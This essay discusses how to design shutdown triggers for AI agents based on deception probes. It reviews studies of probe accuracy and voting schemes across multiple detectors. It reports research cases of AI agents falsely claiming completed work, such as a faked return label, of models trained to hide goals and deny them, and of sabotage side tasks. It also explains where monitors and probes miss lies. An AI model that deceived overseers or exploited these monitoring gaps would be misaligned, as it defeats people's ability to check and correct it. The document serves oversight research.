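Scarfone and Mell describe a learning or simulation mode that some products offer. In this mode, the product inspects live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Administrators can then correct the settings before they turn blocking on, which lowers the risk of cutting off legitimate users. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment of its probe cascade was also an observe-only trial. Reviewing the results of such a trial can take little time. If a system would have refused 500 of a million queries, a reviewer spending five minutes on each refusal would finish in about 42 hours.

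An observe-only period would very probably have caught McAfee's error, because thousands of computers would have reported the same Windows file as a virus and gone on working. It would not have caught CrowdStrike's, because the program crashed while reading the rule, before there was any action to withhold. Staged release would have limited the damage from both. Both safeguards delay protection, which gives a new virus time to spread or lets a newly discovered jailbreak keep working, so developers responding to an attack will be tempted to skip the observe-only period.

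Observe-only testing also misses the effects of the intervention itself. If MCAS had run in an observe-only mode with a faulty sensor, it would probably have logged one false activation and looked fairly harmless. It began activating repeatedly when pilots adjusted the trim to undo a real push. Steering can have the same problem, because it changes the model's activations that the probe reads next. To learn how the full loop behaves, a developer eventually has to let the probe trigger steering, preferably in test conversations and at low strength.

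Observation can also miss rare faults. An airline could watch MCAS for years without seeing a sensor fail. This is less of a problem for probes, because a probe that misreads pharmacists will do so every day, and a few weeks of logs should contain many examples. These are hard to recognise, though, because a reviewer has only the text and may well make the same mistake as the probe.

Attackers can also exploit an automatic block by making a legitimate user look malicious, so that the system cuts that user off. These false readings are deliberate, unlike those caused by birds or heart rhythms. Limiting the system's authority, as Boeing did to keep a false reading from overpowering the pilot, helps here too. An attacker has little to gain from provoking a reading that can only pause one session for a few minutes without a second check, but may have a lot to gain if the reading can close an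 account or shut down a service.

Antivirus software can also avoid false alarms by comparing a suspicious file with a known original. Microsoft knows exactly which bytes belong in each genuine copy of svchost.exe, so a security program can leave a matching file alone without judging what it is for. Probes have no equivalent check. A developer should keep a list of harmless requests that a probe must never block, but a request that matches the list exactly could still come from someone who means harm.

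## Designing a shutdown trigger that tolerates false readings

Most of these borrowed safeguards can be combined in one design. Suppose a company has an AI agent that checks suppliers' invoices, pays them and reports what it has done. A deception probe reads the agent's activations and can suspend the agent if they suggest it is lying. A missed lie could conceal a fraudulent payment, and a false alarm could leave hundreds of suppliers unpaid. How much power the probe should have depends partly on how accurate such probes are.

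### How well deception probes work

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the probe that much later work starts from. The researchers gave a model simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction it had received. The paper reports that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate.

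*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the experiment at UK AISI and found that the original code set the threshold incorrectly. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With a threshold set using whole-answer scores, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes much stronger probes from the research organisation FAR.AI, trained on about 153,000 transcripts to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. After each step of a task, the system asks the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "Yes" and then "No", scores each with the probe, and takes the difference. This removes whatever the rest of the conversation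 adds to both scores.

On SHADE-Arena, a test that gives agents a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a strict threshold, where each detector flagged 1% of harmless steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B. There, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3. But the researchers set the thresholds on the same sessions they tested, which an operator can't do with live traffic. A 1% rate per step is also far too high for triggering a suspension, because a harmless 50-step task would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

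Probes can also detect some lies that leave no trace in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials at a 2% false positive rate. With free users, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. A probe could therefore find no deception in an agent that would be dangerous in a different role.

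Results on other models trained to hide something are mixed. In one of Cooney and colleagues' examples, a model used feminine endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. On models like this, the 2025 probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop came from a threshold that no longer fit. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven models of this kind and the Bird Labs model, and got AUCs above 0.90 on five of the eight. However, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the goal worked about as well.

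A probe with a high AUC can also detect poorly at the thresholds a shutdown trigger needs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks that went wrong. One agent had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. It wrote its own "return label" file, emailed that, and reported sending the printable label. A probe for such false claims had an AUC of 0.979. When set to flag 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs, compared with 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts from Gemini agents, so it measured how another model represented the agents' accounts rather than the agents' own internal states.

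### What the label should mean

To measure a deception detector's error rates, a developer needs examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers mostly don't have them. A model's false statement could be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or an attempt to change what someone believes, like a poker player's bluff, and researchers often can't tell which from the transcript.

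Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model's false statement is a lie. In one test prompt, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also wrote stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if writing fiction. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answers were honest.

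A probe trained on such examples may learn to detect play-acting rather than deceit. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that probes of the 2025 type often flag fiction and role-play. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing. The best alternative, trained with prompts about lying under pressure, reached 0.697, though the researchers identified it only after seeing the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares fabrication, exaggeration and omission as training examples and finds no consistent order of difficulty across datasets and layers.

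The company can avoid much of this by choosing a narrower label. It needs to know whether its agent has made a false statement about a payment, which bank records can usually establish, rather than whether the agent is a schemer. A narrow label also helps the company choose a proportionate response. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the deception they could classify was plain falsification, such as claiming to have deleted emails after deleting none. For a single false claim like that, correcting it and checking the agent's other claims may be enough.

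### Two votes out of three

A nuclear reactor's protection system typically measures a critical quantity, such as coolant pressure, with several separate instruments. In a two-out-of-four system, the reactor shuts down when any two of the four readings cross the limit. Chemical plants often use two out of three. In both designs, a single faulty instrument can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

Suppose the company has three detectors, each with a false positive rate p of 1% and a miss rate q of 10%. If their errors are independent, two-out-of-three voting gives

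false positives = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.03%

misses = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 2.8%

Both rates fall, which moving a single detector's threshold can't achieve. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's errors have a cause that affects all the detectors at once. If e is the error rate of one detector, β the shared fraction and V(x) = 3x²(1 − x) + x³ the voting formula, then

system error = β·e + (1 − β·e)·V((1 − β)·e)

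| Rule | False positives, independent | Misses, independent | False positives, a tenth shared | Misses, a tenth shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% | 0.10% | 25% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 1.3% |

The shared cause quadruples the false positives of two-out-of-three voting but raises its misses by only about a sixth. Two independent false positives rarely coincide, so even a small shared cause accounts for most of the total. Adding detectors can't get false positives below 0.1% or misses below 1% unless the company also removes the causes the detectors share. If half of each error is shared, two-out-of-three voting gives 0.51% false positives and 5.7% misses, about half the error rates of a single detector.

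*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the point that redundant barriers can fail together if they share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure. Errors in AI systems can also overlap a great deal. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 0.25% of the time. With the correlation measured in a real pipeline, they would fail together 1.67% of the time, or 6.7 times as often.

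### Detectors that fail for different reasons

Running three probes on the same agent would take little compute, but if they were trained on the same labels, they would probably share many errors. They also read activations from the same model, so one update to that model can shift all their scores at once.

Combining probes that read different layers may not help much. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the pair of instructions used in training, one honest and one deceptive, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer explained 2.7% and the set of factual statements 2.5%. These figures are for overall performance, so they don't directly show which probes fail on the same inputs. Still, they suggest that a probe trained with different instructions would add more variety than one that reads another layer.

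A better set of detectors for the invoice agent would be a probe, a text monitor built on another company's model, and an ordinary program that compares the agent's reports with the bank's records. The program raises an alarm if the agent reports paying an invoice and the bank shows no payment, so it doesn't have to judge intent or tone. It will miss a misleading explanation of a real payment, which the other two might catch. A second probe could also help if its training examples and labels came from a different source than the first's.

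Different kinds of detectors can still rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns that a group of AI judges will fail together if they all rely on the same corrupted source. It also cites classic studies in which separately written programs made the same errors because they shared a specification or received the same difficult inputs. In the invoice case, a forged delivery note could mislead both the agent and the text monitor. The probe would have nothing to detect either, because the agent would be honestly reporting what it had read. A warehouse record would be better evidence.

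*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a safety technique whose failure modes differ from those of the other techniques can deserve priority over a more reliable one that shares them. Suppose a company has a detector that misses 10% of lies and wants to add a second. Either one can raise an alarm. If the second also misses 10%, but half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, the pair misses about 5% of lies. A worse detector that misses 20%, but independently of the first, would reduce that to 2%.

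The company can measure how much its detectors' false positives overlap by running them all on the same honest sessions. In 100,000 sessions, two independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would both fire about 10 times. If they shared a tenth of their false positives, they would both fire about 108 times.

The arithmetic for voting assumes that every detector has a chance of catching every lie, which isn't always true. The Bird Labs model's denial reads the same whether it is true or false, so a text monitor can't tell the difference, and an action check may have no record to compare it with. The other detectors would then outvote the probe even when it was right. A lone alarm from the probe should therefore trigger some response, though a milder one than suspension.

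### A response for each level of evidence

| What fires | What the system does | Who can reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one detector, briefly | Saves the session for review | No reversal needed |
| The probe alone, with a very high or sustained score | Holds new payments for up to ten minutes while a slower text monitor reads the whole session | The system, if the second check finds nothing |
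| Two of the three detectors | Pauses the agent once no payment is half finished, and calls a reviewer | The reviewer |
| Two detectors, and the reviewer agrees | Suspends the agent and withdraws its access to the bank | A manager, on appeal |

Each automatic action leaves the agent's work intact and is easy to undo, so the system never deletes the agent's files or retrains the model automatically.

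Suppose the agent handles 10,000 honest sessions and 10 deceptive ones a day, and a tenth of each detector's errors are shared by all three. If the probe could stop sessions alone, it would stop about 100 honest sessions and 9 deceptive ones. Two-out-of-three voting would stop about 12 honest sessions and almost 10 deceptive ones. If each stopped session takes 15 minutes to review, voting cuts the reviewers' work from about 27 hours a day to about 5.5.

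The system also needs a limit on repeated interventions, as the redesigned MCAS has. If reviewers overturn three of the probe's alarms on the same kind of task, the system could keep logging the probe's readings on those tasks but stop counting them toward a shutdown until someone has retested the probe.

A time limit on a pause needs a default action for when nobody answers, because otherwise the pause is in effect a suspension. For example, after ten minutes without an answer, small payments to established suppliers could go ahead, while large payments and changes to bank details wait for a person.

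The stakes can also determine how the system treats a broken detector. If the system ignores the missing detector (fail-open), the two that remain must agree to trigger a pause. With independent errors, false positives fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to 19%. If the system counts the missing detector as a vote to pause (fail-closed), either of the others can trigger one, which gives 2% false positives and 1% misses. Failing open suits reading invoices, and failing closed suits large payments. With four detectors, the company can take one offline for retraining and still have two-out-of-three voting, which is one reason reactors have a fourth channel.

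Whoever assigned the task should get a notice that quotes the flagged statement and names the detectors that fired. An accountant who had asked for a fake invoice, for example, might reply that it was for a course on spotting fraud. If the reviewer still suspends the agent, someone else should hear the appeal. Overturned cases can go into the test set as examples of honest work that looked deceptive.

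### Testing the trigger and keeping it calibrated

The company can begin with a month of observation only, then turn on the ten-minute hold, and allow automatic pauses once it has seen how the holds affect suppliers and staff.

An observe-only month may contain no serious lies, so the company also has to insert test cases with known answers. Some would be sessions, run against a dummy bank account, in which the agent falsely reports a payment. Others would be negotiations, fictional dialogue and honest reports of failure. Even if the system catches all of 30 inserted lies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The tests should continue after launch, and some should reach the reviewer, who may have stopped reading alerts carefully.

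Inserting lies tests how the system handles lies of the same kind. Cooney and colleagues explain that harder examples are scarce because researchers need a way to detect a lie before they can prove that a model is lying, so test sets contain only lies that somebody could already detect. In Cooney and colleagues' own tests, a judge that read the model's written reasoning did best, partly because they had used that reasoning to select the examples.

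After each model update, the company should retest the probe and set the threshold again, even if the probe still ranks cases well. The retest needs a large sample of honest sessions. If 10 of 1,000 honest sessions score above a threshold, the measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That uncertainty matters because, in Zhang and colleagues' data, detection tripled between false positive rates of 1% and 2%. With 10,000 honest sessions and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

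A reviewer investigating a disputed suspension needs to be able to replay the session. The log should hold the text, the results of every command, the scores, the thresholds, and the exact versions of the model and detectors. Saving the activations as well may be impractical, because six layers of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, take about 49 kilobytes per token, or 4.9 gigabytes for a session of 100,000 tokens. The company can instead run the saved text through the same version of the model and compare the new scores with the recorded ones.

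Default settings may not save enough for replay. The library Khatri describes records the shape and number format of the activations but not their values, and by default it removes the prompt text from logs it sends to an outside service. These choices are sensible for privacy, but an operator who wants replay has to store the text securely elsewhere.

### Should a reading alone be enough?

The main argument for letting a probe act alone is speed. Khatri notes that a probe can flag a request before the model has written anything harmful, whereas a text classifier has to wait for the model's output. An agent can also issue many payments before a reviewer opens the alert. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that text monitors, by design, cannot catch some lies. They recommend probes for any potentially risky model, but as monitors rather than as the sole grounds for a shutdown.

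Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. He is describing what better tools might do, so his hope isn't a reason to trust today's probes.

Neel Nanda replied to this sort of optimism in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He once accepted the argument that safety would have to depend on reading an AI's thoughts, because a deceptive AI could easily fake its words but not its thoughts. He now thinks this argument holds other methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either, since its tools make errors and failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. He expects neither approach to become highly reliable for superintelligent systems without major breakthroughs, and wants a portfolio of methods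 in which interpretability supplies a "de-correlated signal". In the voting arithmetic, that would be a detector with a small β.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert" to probes, which he considers a simple technique that works, but he objects to relying on only one kind of evidence. A commenter on his post added that even a developer who has found a deceptive AI may be unable to convince anyone else without evidence from its behaviour. That matters for a suspension, which a manager may have to defend to suppliers and to the agent's developer.

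Smith and colleagues say developers need evidence that a detector works before they take drastic steps based on it, such as pausing a deployment. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will help alongside other tools, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far from achievable.

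Much of the disagreement goes away if the design treats speed and severity separately. An automatic response is worthwhile on average when

H / C > (1 − a) / a

where a is the share of alarms that are right, H is the harm that a correct response prevents and C is the cost of a mistaken one. In the invoice example, the probe's lone alarms are right about 8% of the time, so H has to be at least 11 times C. A ten-minute hold on payments costs very little and easily passes. Suspending the agent for a day because of one reading probably fails, unless the suspected fraud is large. With two votes out of three, H need only be about 1.3 times C.

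If only 1 session in 100,000 were deceptive, instead of about 1 in 1,000, the probe alone would need a ratio of about 1,100. Nobody has a reliable general figure for how often models lie, and the rate varies greatly between models. When Zhang and colleagues put models under pressure, their judge found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and in none of the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs it could classify.

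A hold works only if the agent's actions pass through something the company controls. If an agent could copy itself to another computer, the quickest safe response to a single alarm would be to freeze the whole process and save its state. That is still reversible, and the company could decide whether to suspend the agent later, when it has more evidence.

For claims about payments, the company can eventually use its own records to measure how often the probe's alarms are correct. If bank statements confirmed 95% of several hundred alarms, suspending the agent based on an alarm alone would be reasonable even when the lie would do only a tenth as much harm as a mistaken suspension. The company can't check alarms about a hidden goal this way, because bank statements don't show whether the agent has one.
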